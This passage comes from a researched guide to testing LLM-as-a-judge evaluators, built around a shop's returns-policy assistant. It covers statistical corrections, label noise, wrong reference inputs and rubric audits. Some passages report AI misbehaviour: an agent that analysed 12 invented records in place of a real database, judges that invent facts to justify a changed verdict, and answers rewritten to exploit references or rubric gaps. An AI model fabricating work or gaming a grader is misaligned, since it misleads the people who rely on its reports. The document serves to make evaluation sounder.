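where n is the number of answers that the evaluator alone has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. Suppose the evaluator passes 600 of 1,000 new answers, and the staff use their 100 bad and 200 good answers for calibration. The standard error is 0.049, so the 95 per cent interval around the corrected 50 per cent is about 10 points on either side. For small samples Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary passes and fails to each estimate and shift the centre slightly, which here gives 40 to 59 per cent.

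Without the correction, the staff would have reported 60 per cent, give or take 3 points, which is a much narrower interval but doesn't contain the true value. In 10,000 simulated repetitions with the same error rates, Lee and colleagues found that the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true value, except at a few levels of quality, while the corrected interval contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

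Having the evaluator grade more answers would barely help the shop. Even with an unlimited number, the margin would only fall from 9.7 points to 8.2, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Choosing which answers to label does more. When both error rates are small, the shortest interval comes from

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)]

For the shop, this ratio is about 1.15, or 161 bad answers and 139 good ones, which reduces the margin to 8.8 points. The staff won't know the error rates at the start, but they can estimate them with a pilot of about 10 answers of each kind, as Lee and colleagues suggest.

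Drawing extra bad answers from those that the evaluator has failed overstates its specificity, because the sample then contains too many of the bad answers that it catches. Customer complaints are a safer source in that respect, provided the evaluator is about as accurate on the answers customers complain about as on ordinary ones.

People who are going to label 300 answers could instead label 300 of this week's answers and report the result without using an evaluator. If half the answers were good, the margin would be 5.7 points, which is smaller than any the correction has achieved so far. Lee and colleagues found that for the correction to give a smaller margin than direct labelling, an evaluator with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be at least about 0.85, even when it can grade an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judge models they tested on Chatbot Arena,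 where users vote between two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

The correction is therefore useful mainly because a team can reuse the same estimates of q1 and q0 for as long as they stay accurate, whereas direct grading needs new labels every week. The estimates may stay accurate even if the assistant gets much better or worse, since the formula doesn't assume that the calibration set has the same share of good answers as the new material.

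### Prediction-powered inference

A second method spends the labels differently. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human verdicts on a random sample and uses the evaluator to adjust for the luck of the draw. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes its refined version, PPI++, as

θ = Y + λ(p_test − p_cal)

Y is the share of the labelled sample that people passed, p_cal is the share of it that the evaluator passed, and p_test is the share of the remaining answers that the evaluator passed. Suppose the staff label 300 of this week's answers and pass 52 per cent. The evaluator passes 62 per cent of those 300 but only 60 per cent of the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than the rest. With λ at 0.63, the estimate is 0.52 + 0.63 × (0.60 − 0.62), or about 51 per cent.

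The number λ controls how much the evaluator counts. When the evaluator has graded far more answers than people have, the best value is approximately

λ = θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]

As J approaches 0, so does λ, and the estimate comes to depend only on the human labels, so a poor evaluator does little damage. The Rogan-Gladen correction instead divides by J, so a poor evaluator makes its result very unstable.

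The margins below are for 300 labels, with half the answers good, q1 at 0.9, q0 at 0.7, and an evaluator that has graded an unlimited number of answers.

| Method | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±7.3 |
| Human labels alone | ±5.7 |
| PPI++ | ±4.5 |

PPI++ is the most precise, but the labelled sample has to represent the material being scored. Suppose the staff reused their old calibration set, in which they had passed 67 per cent and the evaluator had passed 70 per cent. With this week's pass rate of 60 per cent, their estimate would be 0.67 + 0.63 × (0.60 − 0.70), or about 60 per cent, although the true rate is 50 per cent. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give 50 per cent from the same labels, as long as the evaluator's error rates hadn't changed.

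Fiedler shows that when PPI++ uses one model's labels to estimate another's accuracy, the estimate is unbiased only if λ is 1/J, which turns the formula into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

### When the correction reverses a ranking

Reusing error rates is safe only if the evaluator makes errors at the same rates on the new material. Suppose the shop is comparing assistant A, which is right 50 per cent of the time, with assistant B, which is right 45 per cent of the time. The evaluator's sensitivity is 0.9 on both. Its specificity is 0.7 on A but only 0.55 on B, whose wrong answers are neat and confidently worded.

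A's pass rate is 60 per cent. B's is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.45, or about 65 per cent, so the worse model ranks first on raw scores. If the staff have labels only for A and apply A's error rates to B, they estimate B's corrected rate as (0.6525 − 0.3)/0.6, or about 59 per cent. A's corrected rate is 50 per cent, so the correction widens B's false lead from 5 points to nearly 9. With B's own specificity, the formula gives B a corrected rate of 45 per cent.

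Fiedler derives the size of this mistake. In the shop's terms, it is

error in B's score = [θΔq1 − (1 − θ)Δq0] / J

where θ is B's true accuracy, Δq1 and Δq0 are the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity on B minus those on A, and J is the value for A. Here it comes to 0.55 × 0.15/0.6, or about 14 points. More labels for A would only tighten the interval around the wrong answer.

Fiedler found the same failure in real data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning, and Fiedler removed the final answer letter. Two judge models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the benchmark's answer key. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to both models with the judges'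 error rates on Qwen, as a team might if it had already labelled its current model's outputs and was considering a new model.

The last four columns give Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True | Raw | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
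| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

Gemma 3 was better than Qwen in biology, but the raw scores put it well behind and the correction widened the gap. With Mistral as the judge, the corrected interval for the difference ran from −49 to −19 points, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt that Gemma 3 was worse. Mistral had passed 99 per cent of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma 3's. Because the correction used Qwen's rates, it counted as wrong nearly all of the correct Gemma 3 answers that Mistral had rejected.

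Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the estimate was too imprecise to be useful. It was −0.2 points, with an interval from −64 to +53. The interval is this wide because the correction for Gemma 3 divides by a J of about 0.09. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overstated the gap. Fiedler ran it with two judges, each with two amounts of labelling, and the interval excluded the true difference in three of the four cases.

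The J values would have been a warning in biology, where they were low for Gemma 3 and differed between the models by clearly more than chance would explain. In maths they looked acceptable and the difference could have been noise, yet the corrected scores still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats J, and the difference in J between models, as warning signs and not as a test that an evaluator can pass. Checking the difference also requires labels for both models, so reuse saves much less labelling.

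Fiedler's law questions show that a judge can get a comparison right by luck. Mistral, the judge, gave Gemma 3 a raw score of 72 per cent and Qwen 70 per cent, when the true figures were 33 and 31. The two errors of nearly 40 points almost cancelled, so the raw difference was 2.5 points against a true difference of 2.6, and the judge would have seemed excellent to anyone who checked only the comparison.

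Some of the low J values may also be due to a mismatch between the judges' task and the answer key. The judges had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the key recorded only whether the final letter was right. An answer that reaches the right letter through bad reasoning is therefore correct according to the key, but a careful judge would reject it. Both judges passed 74.6 per cent of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, which hints that flaws in those answers, as well as errors by the judges, lowered J.

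### When the labels are wrong

Both corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption openly, with people either agreeing or settling their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. Mistakes in the labels therefore count against the evaluator. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are good and 200 are bad, and the staff mislabel 10 per cent of each group. They mark 260 answers as bad, of which 180 really are. A perfect evaluator would fail those 180 and pass the other 80, so its measured specificity would be 0.69. The Rogan-Gladen correction would then change its accurate pass rate of 80 per cent to 74 per cent, which is the staff's mistaken figure.

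A partial check is to have several people label the same items independently, then compare how well the evaluator agrees with them to how well they agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) did this with answers scored for accuracy. People's kappa with one another averaged 0.80, and a judge model counted as human-like if its average kappa with them was within one standard deviation of that. The models that qualified scored between 0.78 and 0.82. Human agreement is a realistic target, but a judge can reach it by making the same mistakes as people.

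A judge model can look better than a person if its agreement with the majority of raters is compared with the agreement between individual raters. Suppose three people are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently, and a judge model is exactly as good. Any two of the people agree on 68 per cent of pass-or-fail items. But the majority of the three is right about 90 per cent of the time, so the judge agrees with the majority on 74 per cent. A team that compared 74 with 68 would wrongly conclude that the judge was better than a person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tests for this by also pairing the judge with each person separately, as one more rater, and by holding out each person in turn to take the judge's place. The judge can also look too good if a team selects the items on which its raters disagreed and then measures the same raters' agreement on those items, because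 that agreement is bound to be low. To avoid this, the paper uses one group of raters to sort the items and another to measure agreement.

People can disagree about which answer is better even when they label carefully. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), people compared pairs of answers on single attributes and also chose an overall winner. They agreed on 92 per cent of the attribute comparisons but only 62 per cent of the overall choices. The second figure is lower than it would be for ordinary material, because nearly all of the 23 cases were ones on which people had disagreed. Still, the contrast suggests that people often see the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. A written rule about which criterion comes first might settle such disagreements, which more careful labelling would not.

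Other items have more than one defensible verdict even for a single rater. Suppose the shop's policy allows 30 days for returns, and the assistant tells a customer that they have "a month". The same staff member could reasonably pass that answer because a month is about 30 days, or fail it because February has 28. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when raters have to choose one label for items like this in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

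Suppose 70 of 100 answers are clear and 30 are borderline, and the staff, forced to choose, pass all 30. Judge A gets every clear answer right but fails the borderline ones. Judge B gets 14 of the clear answers wrong and passes the borderline ones. B agrees with the staff on 86 answers and A on only 70, so the staff would choose B, even though B made 14 plain mistakes and all of A's verdicts were defensible.

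Guerdan and colleagues compared forced choices with "response sets", in which a rater marks every label that could reasonably apply. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31 per cent worse than those chosen with response sets. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, Mistral Small ranked first on a toxic-comment task by response sets but second from last by forced choice. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by forced choice, but its decisions about which outputs were toxic were 30 per cent less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

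Forcing raters to choose one label discards information that better statistics can't recover. For example, 65 per cent of raters might pass an answer and 35 per cent fail it when all of them are certain. The same split would appear if 50 per cent were certain it should pass, 20 per cent were certain it should fail, and the other 30 per cent thought either label would do and divided evenly. Guerdan and colleagues prove that raters' full views can be recovered only if the options cover every combination of labels that a rater might consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding a "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are defensible.

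The person who uses the score then has to decide how to count the borderline items. A moderator might treat a possibly toxic comment as toxic, since letting it through would do more harm than removing it. Suppose 30 of the shop's 300 answers are borderline, and the staff had passed 18 and failed 12. The assistant was right 71 per cent of the time if all 30 should pass, and 61 per cent if all 30 should fail. Until somebody decides whether "a month" is good enough, the staff should report both figures.

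## Checking what the evaluator is given: how wrong inputs produce convincing wrong verdicts

Even a well-calibrated evaluator gives wrong verdicts if it is given the wrong facts. Suppose the shop cut its returns period from 60 days to 30 in January, but an employee mistakenly gave the evaluator last year's policy page. Of 200 answers from the assistant, 150 correctly give the period as 30 days and 50 give it as 60. The evaluator compares each answer with the old page, so it fails the 150 correct answers and passes the 50 wrong ones. All 200 verdicts are wrong, and the evaluator reports the assistant's accuracy as 25 per cent instead of 75 per cent.

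The judge model read the page accurately, applied the rubric correctly and gave a reason for each verdict, such as "the answer gives 30 days, but the policy allows 60". The error was already in the input, so most checks on the judging miss it.

| Check | Result with last year's page |
|---|---|
| Run the evaluator again | All 200 verdicts stay the same |
| Give the same page to a panel of three judge models | The panel is unanimous |
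| Pad or reformat the answers | No verdict changes |
| Read the reasons | Each one quotes the page correctly |
| Compare with staff who label from the same page | 100 per cent agreement |
| Compare with staff who know the current policy | No agreement at all |

An old calibration set would not help either. If the staff had tested the evaluator last autumn, when the page was still correct, they might have found a sensitivity and specificity of 1, and the Rogan-Gladen correction would leave the 25 per cent unchanged. Both rates are now 0, so the formula should give (0.25 + 0 − 1)/(0 + 0 − 1), or 75 per cent, but the staff could learn the new rates only from someone who knows the real policy.

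A score of 25 per cent would at least make somebody look, but smaller mistakes are easier to miss. Suppose the page is current except for one line about who pays the return postage, and 10 of the 150 correct answers mention postage. The evaluator fails those 10 and the pass rate drops from 75 to 70 per cent, which the staff would probably blame on the assistant. If they then rewrote the assistant's instructions until the 10 answers passed, the score would recover, but the assistant would be giving customers the wrong postage rule.

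### References that the judge follows or overrides

A judge model might catch a wrong input if it already knows the truth. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thirteen judge models and questions from four datasets, replacing each question's reference answer with a wrong one. For a question whose correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the replacement was either Jens Lehmann, a plausible substitute, or Joyce John II, a randomly drawn name of someone who is not a footballer. Each judge then graded one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The instructions were to grade against the reference, so a judge that followed them would fail the true answer and pass the false one.

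The table shows the share of verdicts that followed the wrong reference on a set of science questions. When the references were correct, the same five models followed them at least 91 per cent of the time.

| Judge model | Plausible wrong reference | Random wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 96% | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 50% |
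| Qwen-3-30B | 73% | 49% |

GPT-5 followed wrong references almost as closely as right ones, with a gap of at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. If a reference were wrong, nearly all the verdicts GPT-5 based on it would therefore be wrong too. The other models often ignored the reference, especially when it was absurd.

Lee and colleagues count overriding the reference as a failure. That is reasonable when the reference is correct and the judge model's knowledge is out of date, but when the reference is wrong, an override avoids a wrong verdict by luck. A pass or fail alone doesn't show whether the judge relied on the reference or on its own beliefs. The overrides seem to come from the model's own beliefs, since the gap almost disappeared when the researchers used a judge's own mistaken answer as the wrong reference.

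The gap was also small for facts that change quickly, perhaps because models have weaker priors about them. A small shop's returns period is such a fact, and no judge model is likely to have a strong prior about it, so the staff should expect every model to follow last year's page.

Changing the prompt helped only in some cases. On one dataset, a more direct instruction narrowed GPT-4o's gap for random references from 37 to 23 points. On the science questions, step-by-step reasoning widened the gap for random references from 49 to 66 points, though it narrowed the gap for plausible wrong references.

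### Correct references and incomplete rubrics

A correct reference can also mislead a judge model if the model treats one good answer as the only good answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem, along with gaps in rubrics, in *Curse of Knowledge*. They gave six judge models 1,056 pairs of answers from 12 kinds of task, with either a reference or a rubric. Each pair had a known better answer. References raised all six judges' accuracy, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the worse answer in each pair to take advantage of the reference. On these pairs, the reference lowered every judge's accuracy, by 0.2 points (GPT-4o-mini) to 4.5 points (DeepSeek-R1).

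Those losses are small, but the effects were larger in a second test on 400 harder items. In mathematics, the judge had to locate the error in a solution. The researchers rewrote solutions in the style of the reference. In 55 per cent of cases, GPT-4o-mini then missed an error that it had previously located, against 8 per cent when the solution was unchanged. In creative writing, they brought stories closer to the content of the reference. DeepSeek-R1 then raised the score by at least half a point in 53 per cent of cases, again against 8 per cent without the change.

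Incomplete rubrics had a weaker effect. Rewriting stories to exploit what the rubric left out made such a rise 8 to 12 percentage points more common for all five judge models in that test. A language model rewrote the stories, so some may really have improved. In role-playing tasks, where the rubric listed precise deductions, the rate hardly changed for the three general models but roughly doubled for the two reasoning models, to 25 and 30 per cent.

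The shop's rubric has a gap of this kind. An answer could meet all four criteria and also promise a free replacement that the shop doesn't offer. Every judge model that followed the rubric would pass the answer, and the record would show four correct ticks.

Judges can undercount faults when they apply many criteria at once. Li and colleagues found that judges working this way never reported more than about 15 faults, even in dialogues with as many as 20 separate ones. Marking one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none.

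### Judging without the source, or with the wrong one

The shop's policy page is context, which is material the answer has to respect. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured what happens when the judge model lacks context. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give the cost. A judge model that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

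The researchers kept the judge model and its instructions fixed and changed only whether they gave the model the source document. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it (chance is 0.5). The best judge without the document did far worse than the worst judge with it, even though the most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

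Kumar and colleagues explain the ceiling with a result from information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let A be whether an answer is right, X everything that the judge models see, and V₁ to Vₙ the verdicts from n runs or n different judges. Then

I(A; V₁, …, Vₙ) ≤ I(A; X)

where I(A; X) is the amount of information, in bits, that X carries about A. Processing can lose information about A but can't create it. Last year's policy page looks the same whether the current returns period is 30 days or 60. If the two were equally likely, no judge that had only the page and the answer could be right about the deadline more than half the time. Adding judges to the panel increases n and leaves the right-hand side where it was.

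The inequality assumes that the judges' only information about A comes from X. Judge models can also draw on their own knowledge, which is how some of the models in the previous test avoided being misled by wrong references, but that knowledge is an unreliable source.

The theory was much less useful for predicting numbers. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81. The results went in the predicted direction for 50 of them, and only 32 met the researchers' numerical standard. All their forecasts for individual items based on information-theoretic quantities failed. Four of these forecasts needed correlations of 0.15 to 0.30, but the actual values were between −0.10 and +0.02. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when they made them. The measured differences between judges with and without the source don't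 depend on the theory.

A wrong document did more harm than a missing one. The researchers replaced each answer's source with another item's source of the same kind and length. On answers with no errors, the judge's false alarms rose from 12.4 per answer without any source to 20.9 with the wrong one. With the right source there were 7.5. A team that looked only at detection could mistake the wrong document for an improvement, because the share of real errors found also rose, from 61 to 76 per cent. The judge was complaining more, and some of the extra complaints happened to land on real errors. (A small language model decided which complaints matched which errors, so the detection figures are less certain than the false alarms.)

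Adding a correct reference to a correct source can also make a judge less accurate. On news summaries, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.769 with the article alone. When the researchers added a good human-written summary, balanced accuracy fell to 0.618, and the share of correct sentences the judge flagged rose from 31 to 70 per cent. This is probably because two good summaries select different facts, so a judge that relies on the reference will flag true sentences that the reference omits. On questions with a single correct answer, however, adding the reference to the source raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05.

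When the judge was given only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11 per cent of the text, it found 98 per cent as many errors as it did with the whole source, with slightly more false alarms. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered detection by 2 to 5 points. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and hardly affected detection. But a citation rule would not help if the judge were given last year's policy page, because it could cite the old deadline accurately.

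### When a system revises its work on the judge's advice

Many systems use a judge model's comments to improve their own answers, so a wrong verdict can make a correct answer worse. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to instructions containing requirements that a program could check, such as a length limit. The system revised each response once, and the program counted how many requirements the revision met. They repeated the test on factual questions and school mathematics problems.

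| Feedback before the revision | Instructions: requirements met | Factual questions: correct | Mathematics: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From a judge without the needed material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| None, only an order to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| From a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| List of failures from the checking program or answer key | 90% | 81% | 91% |

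On instruction-following, the uninformed judge's feedback was worse than no feedback. The system fixed about as many requirements with the feedback (90) as without it (98), but it broke 331 requirements it had already met, compared with 56 without the feedback. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had complained about the requirement itself, and the rest were side effects of other edits. When the researchers repeated the cycle on a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85 to 73 per cent, then to 71 and 68.

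The drop to 70 per cent came from an extreme condition in which the judge received only the response. In a more realistic version, the judge also received the user's request with only the specific requirements removed, and the score fell by 8 points. On factual questions, the judge received the question but not the source, and the score fell by 3.7 points, compared with 3.0 after a bare instruction to revise. That difference is too small to distinguish from noise, so revision itself may have caused most of the harm. The loss on mathematics was within noise. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, scores also fell on all three tasks when the information was withheld, but rose on all three when it was provided.

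### Earlier opinions about the work

Some judge models can gather evidence by running code, querying a database or opening the files that an AI agent produced, and they might seem safer because they can check the material instead of trusting it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four such judges on five sets of agent tasks, for which separate software had established whether the agent succeeded. Each judge first assessed a task three times without seeing any earlier opinion, and the majority result was taken as its normal verdict. It then assessed the same task three more times with a false note, attributed to an expert, claiming the opposite.

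The table gives the share of each judge's correct verdicts that the note overturned, averaged over the five sets of tasks. The last column gives what each judge's accuracy would be if a false note accompanied every task the judge would otherwise get right.

| Judge model | Correct verdicts overturned | Range across task sets | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with false notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
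| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 36–48% | 76% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 12–77% | 72% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 6–48% | 71% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 3–27% | 75% | 67% |

The judge that was most accurate without notes became the least accurate with them, so a team can't infer a judge's resistance to bad advice from its ordinary accuracy. Sonnet's low figure may make it look better than it is, because Sonnet had produced the work in two of the five sets.

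Brown and colleagues sorted the overturned verdicts into three types of failure. In over-trust, the judge collects the right evidence and reaches the right conclusion, but then defers to the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records into a database as instructed, but still failed the agent. In under-investigation, the judge stops at the first sign that the note is right. In one case, an agent had analysed 12 invented employee records instead of a real database of about 300,000. Without a note, the judge found this and gave 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a favourable note, it never queried the real tables and gave 95. In hallucination, the judge invents a fact or an extra requirement to justify the new verdict.

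Three people who did not know the automatic labels classified 97 of these failures. By majority vote, they attributed 73 per cent to over-trust, 18 per cent to under-investigation and 9 per cent to hallucination. Telling a judge to investigate more is unlikely to solve the problem, since in most cases it had already found the answer. For the two Claude judges, verdicts that followed longer investigations were overturned somewhat more often, though hard tasks may cause both the longer investigations and the overturned verdicts.

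Deferring to an expert's note that contradicts the judge can correct a mistake. Notes corrected 30 per cent of Sonnet's wrong verdicts. A one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18 to 5 per cent, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts corrected from 30 to 12 per cent. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would face, so it may work less well elsewhere. Even a tentative remark from someone who claimed no authority overturned about 11 per cent of correct verdicts, averaged across judges and task sets.

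The shop's simplest precaution is to keep earlier verdicts out of the judge model's input. If a customer complaint prompted the review, the judge can assess the answer without seeing it, and the staff can then compare the judge's verdict with the complaint. When an earlier opinion has to stay in, the staff can run a sample with and without it and count the verdicts that change.

### Tracing inputs and planting errors

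The easiest check is to trace every input to its origin. The evaluator record should name each input's source, the person responsible for it and the date it takes effect. The shop's staff would compare the attached page with the one on the website, and then ask whoever sets the policy, because the website could be out of date too. They also need to trace everything derived from the page. After they replace the page, a reference answer written last year still gives 60 days, and so does a criterion that mentions the old deadline. The judge model would then have conflicting inputs, and the experiment with news summaries suggests that it might rely on the reference answer.

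Staff can plant errors to test whether the evaluator catches them. For example, they could write 20 answers, 10 with this year's deadline and 10 with last year's, and mix them with ordinary work. If the page attached for the evaluator is last year's, it would judge all 20 incorrectly. This test only works if the person writing the answers gets the correct deadline from another source. If they copy it from the attached page, the evaluator will get a perfect score even though the page is out of date.

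The staff can also plant an error in a copy of the page, such as changing the deadline to 45 days, and check whether the verdicts change to match. If they do, the judge model relies on the page, and any error in the page can make its verdicts wrong. If they don't, the model is using something else, perhaps an old reference answer or a typical returns period, and the staff need to find out what.

### Mismatched material and missing inputs

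A cruder test is to give the evaluator material unrelated to the work. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) reports such a test from a competition in which evaluators scored answers from 0 to 100 according to a supplied text. In one set of items, the organisers either shuffled the words of the answer or swapped in an unrelated text, and they expected scores near 0. The average score fell from 83 to 33 for an evaluator based on Gemma-3-27B and from 66 to 13 for one based on GPT-4.1-nano, but only from 62 to 55 for one based on Mistral-7B. These are small models, and a stronger judge would probably do better, but a team can run the same test on its own evaluator in an afternoon.

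In one case, after the swap, the text described the election committee of a Czech political party, but the question asked how genetically modified bacteria produce human insulin. One system ignored the text and explained the process from general knowledge. The Gemma evaluator gave this answer 95, although the task was to answer from the text. An evaluator that scores this way might pass the shop's assistant for describing how returns usually work.

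Agreement between evaluators also fell on some of the altered items. When the organisers swapped answers between questions, pairs of evaluators placed the answer in the same third of the scale 43 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 90 per cent for answers by experts. Šindelář and Bojar suggest that low agreement could serve as a warning, but it is an unreliable one, since one pair still agreed 85 per cent of the time when the words of the question were in random order. Last year's policy page would not trigger the warning, because the page is clear and fits the questions.

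Removing inputs one at a time shows which of them the verdicts depend on. Kumar and colleagues tested every combination of several inputs on 166 answers. For the language-model judge, the whole increase in errors found came from providing the source. Explicitly stating the requirements for the answer removed the most false alarms, and including the user's question neither helped the judge find more errors nor reduced false alarms. If the shop's verdicts stayed the same without the policy page, the staff would know that the judge model was not using it. If many verdicts changed, they would know to check that page most carefully.

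Removing inputs one at a time can fail to reveal an error that appears in two of them. If the old page and an old reference answer both give 60 days, removing only one leaves the verdicts unchanged, and the staff might conclude that neither matters. When several inputs contain the same fact, the staff should also remove them together.

### Checking a sample from outside the evaluator

None of these tests can establish the shop's actual policy. To do that, somebody has to check a sample of verdicts against a source the evaluator doesn't use, such as the person who approves refunds or the shop's records of refunds paid. Kumar and colleagues followed the same principle when they checked revised answers with a program or an answer key. A second judge model might have shared the first one's errors and counted worse answers as improvements.

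The size of the sample depends on how common the error is. If wrong input affects a share r of the verdicts, a random sample of n verdicts misses it entirely with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ

Last year's deadline affects every answer (r = 1), so checking a single verdict is enough to find the error. The postage mistake affects 10 of 200 answers (r = 0.05), so a sample of 30 would miss it about 21 per cent of the time, and a sample of 60 about 5 per cent. Rare errors are quicker to find by checking the input directly. If the policy page contains a dozen rules, the person who approves refunds can read them all in a few minutes.

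## Revising the evaluator and testing it again

Some faults have an obvious fix. If the evaluator has last year's policy page, the staff replace it with the current one. But most wrong verdicts have several possible causes. Because the rubric is the easiest part to edit, a team may keep rewording a criterion when the problem is a missing document or a weak judge model. The table matches five common faults to the part that should change.

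| Fault | Evidence for it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Vague criterion | Staff disagree with one another when they apply it | The wording of the rubric |
| Missing context | Verdicts improve when the judge model sees another document | The supplied material |
| Unwanted feature | Verdicts move when only length, formatting or a name changes | The input, if staff can remove the feature before judging; otherwise the rubric or the judge model |
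| Weak judge model | A stronger model gets the same items right with the same rubric and material | The judge model |
| Wrong procedure | Verdicts improve when the model marks one criterion at a time, or the marks are right but the combined score is wrong | The procedure |

Of the 30 bad answers that the shop's evaluator passed, 18 copied the policy page. Nothing in the rubric forbids that, so the rubric should change. For the other 12, the staff can change one part of the evaluator at a time and run it again, first with a separate request for each criterion and then with a stronger judge model. Each test should also include answers that the evaluator judged correctly. All 12 are bad answers that passed, so if the staff tested only those, any change that made the evaluator stricter would seem to help, even one that made it fail everything.

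### Auditing and repairing a rubric

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, set out a way to find and repair faults in rubrics that apply to many different tasks. In their opening example, a judge model has to reward answers that are helpful, factual and clear. It might give a high score to a fluent answer that invents a 60-day returns period when the policy allows 30 days. Their audit has four axes:

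1. Structural adequacy is how well formed the criteria are. Three judge models vote on whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, avoids contradicting itself, relies only on material the judge can see, describes concretely what earns a high or low score, and makes clear when it applies.
2. Reliability is how stable the verdicts are when another judge model applies the rubric, when the same model runs again, and when someone rewords the criteria without changing their meaning.
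3. Preference fit is how well the rubric accounts for people's choices between pairs of responses. It includes how often the criteria apply and how many separate qualities they measure.
4. Adversarial robustness is how hard it is to get a high score while defeating the purpose of a criterion.

The last axis uses three models. The first writes responses meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent, and the second scores them from 0 to 10. The third, which isn't given the scores, judges whether each high-scoring response is a violation. The "verified fool rate" is the share of attempts that score at least 7 and that the third model confirms as violations. These rates are approximate because the third model makes mistakes. On 42 responses that people also labelled, it marked 22 as violations, of which people confirmed 16, and it missed 3 others.

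Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from five earlier methods and one of their own, which starts from 1,000 pairs of responses, each labeled with a human preference. For each pair, a language model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the responses differ, then merges criteria that measure the same thing. On one dataset, merging reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 711, from which the method picked 20. The table gives averages over four datasets, before any repair. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 1 when judges agree perfectly.

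| Source of the rubric | Structure, out of 5 | Agreement between judges | Pairs with a changed verdict in five runs | Verified fool rate | Accuracy at predicting people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 38% | 52% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 14% | 30% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 26% | 50% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 35% | 44% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 28% | 33% | 68.2% |
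| PReMISE | 4.21 | 0.53 | 26% | 46% | 65.0% |

No source did best on every measure. Auto-Rubric led in three columns, but its judges agreed least, and on one dataset its average criterion applied to only 3 per cent of prompts. One criterion, for example, concerns the replacement for an outdated function in a particular text editor. A criterion that rarely applies is hard to exploit but also of little use. Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement and the highest fool rate, so agreement between judges is not evidence that a rubric is hard to exploit.

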